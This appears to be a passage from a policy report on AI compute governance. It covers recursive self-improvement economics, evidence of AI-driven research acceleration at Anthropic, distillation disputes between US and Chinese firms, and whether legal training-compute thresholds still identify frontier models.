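Barnett's innovations came from people, and a shortage of chips doesn't reduce the number of people. It does limit AI systems that write code, run experiments and interpret the results, because they run on the same chips as the experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how they divide their compute and how much of their research is done by AI. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12 percent of its R&D compute during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes an OpenAI statement that the share of the company's research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in the six months to July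 2026.

If AI systems improve the algorithms behind their successors, and the successors are then better at research, progress could speed up without more people or chips. Whether it does depends on the returns to research, r, where doubling a field's total research effort to date multiplies the efficiency of its algorithms by 2ʳ. If r is greater than 1, each round of improvement makes the next one come faster. If r is less than 1, the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than the AI researchers improve, and the process slows down.

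Epoch AI describes published estimates of r as falling on both sides of 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a more detailed condition, which doesn't assume that a better model adds research effort in a fixed proportion. Progress becomes self-sustaining if

returns to research × e × 6.5 > 1

Here e is the proportional increase in research effort from each point a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 6.5 comes from the relationship between training compute and that index. The economists set the returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research resources had both grown about threefold a year. Progress is then self-sustaining if each point on the index adds at least 15 percent to research effort.

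To estimate the actual figure, the economists compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no help at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded, which is well short of 15 percent. They think the survey exaggerated the gain, but also that the effect per point is rising.

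This conclusion depends on how fast software has improved. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess for Epoch AI, and research inputs have grown threefold a year, the returns to research are 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. If efficiency has grown 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to 18 percent.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

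The calculation also assumes that AI researchers can get enough compute for their experiments. If a thousand new researchers have to share the same chips, most of them may spend their time waiting for results. Or they may think harder about which experiments to run, learn more from small ones and catch errors before wasting a run.

One model, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, allows partial replacement:

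software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

At the other extreme, labour and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis, so whichever is scarcer sets the pace. The two assumptions give very different results for a laboratory that starts with a balance of both:

| Change | Pace of progress with partial replacement | Pace with no replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Four times the labour, same compute | 2.1 times | Unchanged |
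| Same labour, half the compute | 0.73 times | 0.5 times |
| Four times the labour, half the compute | 1.6 times | 0.5 times |
| Half the labour and half the compute | 0.5 times | 0.5 times |

In the third case, a country that loses half its research chips can more than make up for the loss with AI researchers if they can replace chips, but its progress halves if they can't. In the last case, AI systems do all of a laboratory's research, so halving its chips halves both its research labor and its computing power for experiments. Its progress then halves whether or not researchers can replace chips. The same cut could reduce progress by as little as 27 percent in a laboratory that depends on human researchers, so automation may make research more vulnerable to a shortage of chips.

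There is little evidence on which assumption is closer to the truth. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and experimental compute to estimate how easily each can replace the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they helped to write, describes the findings as inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with frontier models. If they do, a fixed stock of research chips supports fewer useful experiments each year, and additional researchers help less and less. The paper suggests that a laboratory could settle the question by giving its teams random amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each.

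One test suggests that AI agents doing AI research soon stop finding improvements. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT and compared the cost of their improvements with the cost of improvements by human contributors. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but made almost no further progress once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run. The human contributors' returns fell much more slowly. But this was a single small task, and hundreds of hours of earlier human work may have made further improvements unusually hard to find.

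A shortage of compute could also limit the final training run. If the best new methods deliver their full benefit only in large models, as the Transformer's growing advantage suggests, better ideas alone won't produce much better models. Mainly for this reason, Ho considered a rapid acceleration less likely in February 2026 than before reviewing the evidence, but did not rule it out.

### The evidence from Anthropic

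For 11 weeks between August and October 2026, METR researchers examined Anthropic's data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they also saw no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would prevent further acceleration.

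The size of the acceleration is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4-fold when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

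Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but disputes the 80 percent. R&D compute, which is used for experiments, is separate from training compute. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more R&D compute to test their additional ideas, and some of the resulting progress is due to the chips. In the formula above, if labour and R&D compute grow by the same factor, compute accounts for 45 percent of the gain. After allowing for the growth in R&D compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

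Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Research at a company whose compute is growing that quickly can't show what would happen to AI-assisted research if the supply of chips stopped. METR's failure to find a bottleneck is therefore good evidence that AI can speed up research when compute is plentiful, but it does little to show that chip controls wouldn't slow that research.

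### Limiting the compute used for research

Tadepalli argues that the importance of R&D compute is a reason for rules that restrict it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes such a rule. Each company would record the chip-hours, user, model and kind of work for every job on its chips, classify the work as capabilities research or something else, and publish the totals. Governments or companies could then agree on a maximum share of compute for capabilities research. In the paper's example, capabilities research falls from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent, and 51 percent goes to serving customers.

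Under the partial-replacement formula, such a cut would slow software progress by about 40 percent if total compute stayed constant and people did all the research. If AI systems did all the research and their running time counted towards the limit, the slowdown would be 70 percent. Companies would have a strong incentive to disguise research as serving customers, and Dean and Larsen concede that simple record-keeping wouldn't catch determined cheating. They think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 percent.

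Export controls work differently because they reduce a rival's compute without limiting the exporter's. Suppose the rival has an eighth of the leader's R&D chips and the same number of equally skilled human researchers. With partial replacement, it discovers new methods at about 39 percent of the leader's pace. If AI systems do the research on both sides, the figure drops to 12.5 percent. The leader's advantage in chips would then also give it an advantage in algorithms, if it could keep its methods secret. If they leaked, the rival would still need chips to test and adapt them, but it wouldn't have to repeat the whole search.

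The same acceleration makes it harder to keep capabilities rare. If software progress went twice as fast and the new methods became public, the 16 unmonitored chips could train a dangerous model after 2.8 years instead of 5.6. The discoveries would come from the large laboratories, so tighter limits on small clusters wouldn't prevent them. A ban on large training runs might not either, because the laboratories could still use their chips for experiments that each stay below the threshold. For this reason, some proposed bans would also restrict research into better algorithms.

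## Can better data or copying from stronger models replace chips?

A ban on algorithm research might not stop compute requirements from falling, because better data also reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. Developers can prepare that data themselves or collect it from a stronger model, which is called distillation. Distillation became the subject of a diplomatic dispute between the United States and China in 2026.

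### How better data saves compute

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, whether or not the model learns anything from it. If half of a dataset is spam and duplicated pages, removing that half also halves the training compute and should barely hurt the model. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes two such filters. OpenWebText, from 2019, kept only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about 9 billion tokens in total. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, started with scrapes of the whole internet and used a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model.

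Developers also choose the mix of sources, and the best mix depends on what the model is for. The Pile combines 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions. In the same experiment, the Pile did worse than OpenWebText, probably because the test consisted mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

Where suitable text doesn't exist, developers can have a model write it. They can focus this synthetic text on the skills they want, such as solving mathematics problems step by step. For reinforcement learning, the equivalent of a dataset is a practice environment, which is a simulated website, browser or file system where the model attempts tasks and a program checks the results.

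### Is algorithmic progress mostly data progress?

AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters credit algorithms with gains that came mostly from data. Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Meta trained Llama 2 on mostly random web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge compares this to an exam between a child with no schooling and one whose parents have drilled them for it since birth.

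Spending on data supports the same conclusion. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and Millidge believes most of it came from big AI laboratories. The laboratories pay doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and commission practice environments that copy every visible detail of sites such as Airbnb and Amazon.

Millidge admits the evidence is thin. Qwen3's dataset was also larger than Llama 2's, so the comparison doesn't hold compute constant. Millidge also counts the switch to reinforcement learning on checkable problems as a real algorithmic advance, though it depends heavily on data. He suspects that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more.

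In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho considers Millidge's argument the best one for the view that data explains most software progress. Better data could explain why models kept improving in the year before the review although training compute grew little. But some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress, so Ho doubts that data accounts for all of it.

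As a direct test, Millidge proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a small version of this test. The experimenters took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, about seven hours on one H100. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

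| | Better data | Better model recipe | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gain per year | 1.51-fold | 1.24-fold | 1.57-fold |
| Gain from 2019 to 2025 | 12-fold | 3.7-fold | about 15-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the separate gains. The combined gain is only a third of the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate ones. The experimenters describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding their effects on test scores explains 88 percent of the variation. However, the two seem to overlap considerably in how much compute they save.

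The experiment supports Millidge's claim for small models and easy questions, but it left out post-training, synthetic text and data written by experts. The experimenters also suspect that many improvements in model design matter more at scale. Some of these improvements made large training runs possible by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory.

If data is the main driver, chip controls have a different weakness from the one that algorithms create. Anyone can download a public dataset, so its benefits reach small developers immediately. Developers can keep experts' answers and practice environments private, but export controls on chips don't restrict the money and skilled people needed to buy them. A wealthy rival state can commission its own, while a group with 16 chips probably can't, so private data protects the leaders better against small groups than against a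 rival state.

### What a student model inherits

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This is more efficient than training on ordinary text because the teacher can produce a clear, complete answer to any question the developer chooses.

In 2019, DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT, was an early demonstration of copying from a stronger model. According to figures that Epoch AI quotes, it kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 40 percent fewer weights and 3 percent of the training compute. The compute figure may be too favourable, because it may come from a comparison with RoBERTa, a more heavily trained relative of BERT. DistilBERT's developers reported about 720 chip-hours for DistilBERT and about 24,600 for RoBERTa, which is also a ratio of 3 percent.

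If a developer could copy a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP with the same saving, the student model would need 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At threefold annual software progress, 16 unmonitored H100s could train it after 2.5 years of progress, compared with 5.6 years without copying.

The 3 percent figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Training both models takes 103 percent of the teacher's compute, and if ten developers copy the same teacher, training all eleven models takes 130 percent. Distillation therefore spreads capabilities from developers who have chips to developers who don't. It saves each copier a lot of compute, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to reach a capability first.

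Copying a frontier model's answers can take very little compute. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. If each example were 2,000 tokens long, one pass through them would take about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in under half an hour. Training Apertus, a model of nearly the same size, from scratch took about 700,000 times as much compute.

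The Shanghai project was so cheap because Alibaba had already trained the base model and published its weights. A few thousand examples can teach a capable model how to reason through a problem, but they can't replace the trillions of tokens that gave it its general knowledge. A developer without chips therefore depends on developers who have them for both a base model and a stronger model whose outputs it can copy.

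Copying is also limited by the capabilities of existing models. Ho points out that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reproduce existing capabilities with less compute, but it can't use the same 10²⁵ FLOP to produce higher ones. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation could become dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

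A student model is less strictly limited by its teacher's ability when it also trains with reinforcement learning. The teacher can write problems and grade the student's attempts, and the student can improve from that feedback, perhaps beyond the teacher in a narrow field. This training uses much more compute than imitation because the student has to make many attempts at each problem.

Leading companies distil their own models too. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models this way, and that academics commonly distil companies' models for research. A follower can start distilling a stronger model only once it has access to it. A leader that delays selling a new model therefore lengthens its lead, but loses the revenue it would have earned.

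### The accusations of 2026

In February, OpenAI sent the US House committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distillation attacks, which Mahmood describes in written testimony to the same committee. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and its terms forbid using Claude to train competing models without permission.

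| Company | Alleged exchanges | What Anthropic says it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewrites of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, coordination of tools |

Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic says it has high confidence about which company ran each campaign, but its evidence is mainly account and network records that outsiders can't inspect.

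The US government repeated the charge in stronger terms. In April, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. The agencies claimed that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They also said the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to Reuters' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (2026).

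China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson calls distillation a neutral and common technique, says some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promises countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese firms. Chen and Li (2026), in the state-run Global Times's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, object that the advisory provided no evidence. According to a US official cited by Reuters, Chinese regulators said in private talks in July that they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

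The two sides agree that Chinese companies distil models, but not on whether that is wrong or how much it helps. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### Do the defences work?

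Anthropic says that it detects suspicious patterns of use, shares information with other laboratories and cloud providers, and verifies some types of account more strictly. When its classifiers flag a request to its Fable model as distillation, a weaker model answers and Anthropic tells the user, according to a company statement quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*. Anthropic also restricts how customers can reuse Claude's encrypted records of its reasoning, according to its *Preserved thinking*. This restriction applies to every account that uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's API, but on several other models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Some legitimate customers have to adapt their software as a result.

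*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its measures reduced the amount of reasoning distillers could extract by 90 to 99 percent. With a reduction that large, a campaign that once took a month would take between ten months and about eight years. But distillers can switch to a less protected model, so Anthropic wants other companies to adopt similar defences. Such defences cannot protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone with enough chips can run a private copy.

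Governments had done less by the autumn. In April, a House committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of companies responsible for such copying and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Zhou found that, as of mid-October, the US government had not added any Chinese developer to its trade blacklist over distillation.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) provides the best evidence that defences against distillation matter. Z.ai has delayed its next flagship model, which it had planned to release in November, and a person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards. New US restrictions on renting chips abroad could push the release into 2027. Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to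 a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power altogether. These accounts come from anonymous sources, but they suggest that Chinese companies need both outputs from American models and advanced chips, and that neither fully replaces the other.

Anthropic, which supports export controls, argues that distillation strengthens the case for them because copying at scale also requires advanced chips. This argument holds for the whole process but is weaker for the imitation step. The September advisory alleged that the companies extracted billions of tokens. Training a model with 100 billion active weights on 10 billion copied tokens would take 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in about 11 days. Chip controls mainly restrict the pre-training that comes before imitation and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

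IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* urges the US government to address the two problems together. That makes sense for a government trying to preserve a lead, since a rival that can no longer copy from stronger models has to spend more of its scarce chips on its own experiments. It helps less with keeping a capability rare, because once one model has successfully copied the capability and its weights are public, everyone else can copy from that model.

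### If human text runs out

The stock of human writing is finite, and most of the datasets in the small experiment on data and recipes were selected from the same collection of web pages. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, 20 times what Apertus used, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

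Three hundred trillion tokens are enough to train a model with 15 trillion weights at about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that DeepMind's Chinchilla study found most efficient for training. By the 6 × N × D rule, that training run would use 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But developers often use more text per weight to save on inference, and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* says that frontier models use up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio. At that extreme, the same text would support only 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training, which the largest training runs have probably already passed.

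Developers can also use the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion weights, and found that up to four passes through a dataset were almost as good as fresh text. After that, the benefit fell. Their fitted formula for the fresh text that k passes are worth is

Effective data = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−(k − 1)/15.4))]

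where U is the number of distinct tokens. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original dataset, ten are worth 7.8 times, and 40 are worth about 15 times. Even unlimited repetition never exceeds 16.4 times. Repetition therefore postpones a shortage by a few years at most if the demand for text keeps growing quickly.

The formula also helps explain why the benefit of filtering fades as training runs grow. Suppose a developer has 15 trillion tokens and keeps the best tenth. A small run that needs only 1.5 trillion tokens gets better text without repeating any of it. A run that needs 15 trillion must use the selection ten times, and those ten passes are worth only as much as 11.7 trillion fresh tokens. Large models also have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text without losing much else.

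A shortage of text would barely affect small developers. At the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to weights, 16 H100s running for a year could train a model with about 41 billion weights on 0.8 trillion tokens, less than 0.3 percent of the estimated stock of text. The developers with the most compute would run out of text first. Extra chips would then improve their models less, so their lead in compute would give them less of an advantage.

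Synthetic data could make compute more important, because developers use compute to produce it. Generating a token takes about two operations per model weight, compared with six to train on it. If a developer keeps only one answer in ten, each token kept takes about 20 operations per weight to produce, more than three times the compute needed to train a model of the same size on it. Reinforcement learning similarly adds to the compute needed, since the model must attempt each problem many times. If these methods keep working, compute will matter more after human text runs out than it did before.

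Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Where checking an answer requires a laboratory experiment or an expert's judgement, models can generate unlimited text without adding reliable information. A company with more chips may then soon have to wait for real data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* calls the effectiveness of synthetic text a crucial question but does not test it.

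Developers might instead find ways to learn more from each token. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) asked whether this would help smaller firms compete with companies that hold large amounts of data. They found that smaller firms could build applications they previously lacked the data for, but that large firms might gain more from the improved performance of their systems. Misuse would not necessarily increase as more people gained access, because it would also depend on how much defences improved.

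A method that halves the data a language model needs to reach a given capability also halves the training compute, which brings that capability closer for a group with 16 chips. It also makes the world's supply of text last longer, but this helps only developers large enough to run out of text.

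## Do legal thresholds on training compute still pick out the right models?

Better algorithms, better data and copying from stronger models all let developers reach a given capability with fewer FLOP. This is a problem for laws that use a FLOP threshold to decide which models need oversight, because developers can train increasingly capable models without crossing it.

### The thresholds and what they trigger

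The EU duties in this table come from the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, and the American thresholds from Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025).

| Law | Training compute | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, if the model can generate language | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data |
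| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | The duties above, plus notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing risks, reporting incidents and cybersecurity |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP, alongside a revenue threshold | Transparency requirements |
| US executive order (2023, since rescinded) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Reporting information about the model |

EngGPT2, at 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, falls below all of these thresholds. Apertus, at 6.74 × 10²⁴, falls between the two European ones.

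Passing 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can contest it by showing that the model's capabilities don't justify the label, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also apply the label to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it must amend the threshold when "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" make this necessary.

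The Commission had not changed the threshold by 27 July 2026, when the consolidated text still gave 10²⁵. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. It can now fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or order it to recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

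### Too many models, and the wrong ones

In guidance from early 2025, the European Commission said the AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold should capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far. If the largest training runs have grown fourfold a year since EU lawmakers agreed on the Act in December 2023, the threshold would have to rise to 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026 to stay as close to the frontier as it was in 2023. To keep catching every model as capable as a 10²⁵ FLOP model was in 2023, it would instead have to fall to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming software progress of threefold a year.

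Those two numbers differ by a factor of about 1,700, and the gap grows 12-fold every year. A threshold fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP therefore covers more and more models that are far behind the frontier, while missing more and more that would have been at the frontier when lawmakers chose it. If software progress is tenfold a year, the second number is 10²² FLOP, below even the EU's threshold for calling a model general-purpose.

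By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and 22 more that it thought were below that level but couldn't rule out. Forecasts suggest that the numbers will grow quickly:

| Threshold | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | End of 2028 | – | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Start of 2027 | 30 | 10 to 80 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

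The first row comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by GovAI, and the others from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI's forecast covers only notable models, such as those with high performance or wide use, and counts all versions built on one training run as a single model. A regulator that must handle each version separately could face many more models.

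Even the present count is uncertain, because few companies disclose their training compute. Epoch AI has high-precision estimates for only nine of its 33 models, and it inferred several of the others from test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Mertens and colleagues, in their study of what made the best models better, used an outside estimate about 60 times higher. GPT-4.5 is below California's threshold by the first estimate and about 40 times above it by the second. Researchers checking whether the thresholds work can't demand the true figure from a developer, as the Commission can.

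A training-compute threshold can miss capable models such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a poster at ICML 2026, puts its training compute at about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and notes that it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI believes that o1 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but can't estimate how much. If both are right, the EU's presumption of systemic risk covers o1 but not DeepSeek-R1, even though the two are similarly capable. The Commission could still designate DeepSeek-R1 individually, but someone would first have to recognize that it qualified.

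### Can longer reasoning replace training?

DeepSeek-R1 and o1 both reason at length before they answer. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that this kind of inference compute could undermine thresholds that count only training. The first version of the argument, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), offers a rule of thumb:

Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

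If a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and then runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute (four orders of magnitude more), the rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model would perform almost as well as one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. A user might do this only for a few important tasks, where the extra cost is acceptable.

The main limit is that extra reasoning eventually stops helping. Ord acknowledges this but points out that companies have been raising the limit. On a test of abstract puzzles, OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

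In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested the argument against public data during a fellowship at MIRI, which has proposed banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The essay cites an estimate that learning to reason improved models' scores on some science and mathematics tests as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would have. On those tests, a reasoning model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would do as well as a model without that training that used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as GPT-4 took. Lawmakers chose the 10²⁵ threshold in 2023, when they had models like GPT-4 to consider, so on these tests reasoning alone made that threshold about ten times too high.

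Ruiloba Portilla then estimated how much additional reasoning makes up for less training. On a set of PhD-level science questions, a model had to generate about 25 times as many tokens to match the score of one trained with ten times as much compute. Ord's rule implies 27 times as much inference compute. The essay's own token counts for the whole test, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of only 14, which would mean that less additional reasoning is needed. A smaller model also uses less compute per token. A model with a tenth of the training compute usually has about a third as many weights, so generating 25 times as many tokens takes only about eight times as much compute.

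The reply therefore gives little reason to doubt Ord's exchange rate, but it disputes how long the exchange can continue. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number. Two open models that OpenAI released on the same day allow a cleaner comparison. The larger took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every reasoning setting. It also gained about five times as much as the smaller one from additional reasoning on a test of scientific programming, though the smaller one gained more on a simulation of customer service.

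This is reassuring for a threshold meant to find the most capable models, because at any one time those are still mostly the models with the most training compute. It gives much less assurance that every model below the threshold is harmless. The point at which more reasoning stops helping has risen over time on most of the tests. The data are also sparse, and they leave out the common practice of using more inference to generate many answers and keep the best.

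Ord's position softened during 2025. In his February essay, he warned that inference "threatens to break this entire approach", but in the October version he says thresholds need not be abandoned, since the most capable models will probably still use a lot of compute. In the February essay he also considered a future in which training compute stayed near GPT-4's level and almost all growth went into inference. That hasn't happened, as the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*.

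### Reasoning as part of training

A developer can also use heavy inference during training. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play the board game Go. Its neural network could suggest a move without searching, but the program chose better moves when it used more compute to search through possible continuations. DeepMind had the program play 25,000 games with this search and trained the network to predict the moves the search found. The improved network then guided a stronger search, and the cycle repeated. After 40 days, the network alone played at the level of a human professional, and with search it was far better than any human.

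Language models might improve in the same way, by reasoning at length and then learning to give the resulting answers directly. Ord notes that nobody had publicly made this work by October 2025. Ruiloba Portilla finds only indirect evidence that companies are doing it, such as the falling cost of running models on a standard set of tests. The median estimate is a 73-fold fall per year, while a different average that leaves out one distorted score level gives 27-fold. When models cost less to run, the reasoning that the next model learns from also costs less to produce.

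Ord counts this use of inference as training compute, so it is less likely to stay under the EU's threshold. The cycle would soon use more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ord worries instead that a company could keep its progress secret. The Act requires oversight only when a company places a model on the EU market, so a company could improve its models through many cycles and use them internally while outsiders judged its progress by older models.

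### Why more inference can make chips more important

Export controls won't necessarily weaken when training-compute thresholds do. If a model needs 100 times as much inference compute per task, a company whose chips could have run a million copies can run only 10,000. Ord points out that stealing a model, or downloading one with published weights, then becomes less valuable because whoever takes it still has to pay for inference.

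The effect depends on how many answers someone needs. Suppose a model has 100 billion active weights and its ordinary answers are 1,000 tokens long. With 10,000 times as much reasoning, an answer takes 10 million tokens, or about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s could do the arithmetic for one such answer in about five minutes, and a company that wanted a million a day would need about 58,000 H100s. Chips generally run less efficiently than this when they generate text.

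A rival state that wants AI to do the work of a large part of its economy or army needs far more chips if its models reason at length, and export controls can keep it from getting them. A small group that wants instructions for making one weapon needs only a few answers, so it can run a model at length on each one, which increases the number of models it can use.

Ord nevertheless expects export controls to become less effective, because developers can spread inference across many small data centres, while large training runs work best in one place. Spreading chips out makes them harder to find, which weakens monitoring. But it doesn't reduce the number of chips needed, so limiting how many a country can buy should still work, as long as the country can't smuggle in or rent more.

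### Thresholds as a first filter

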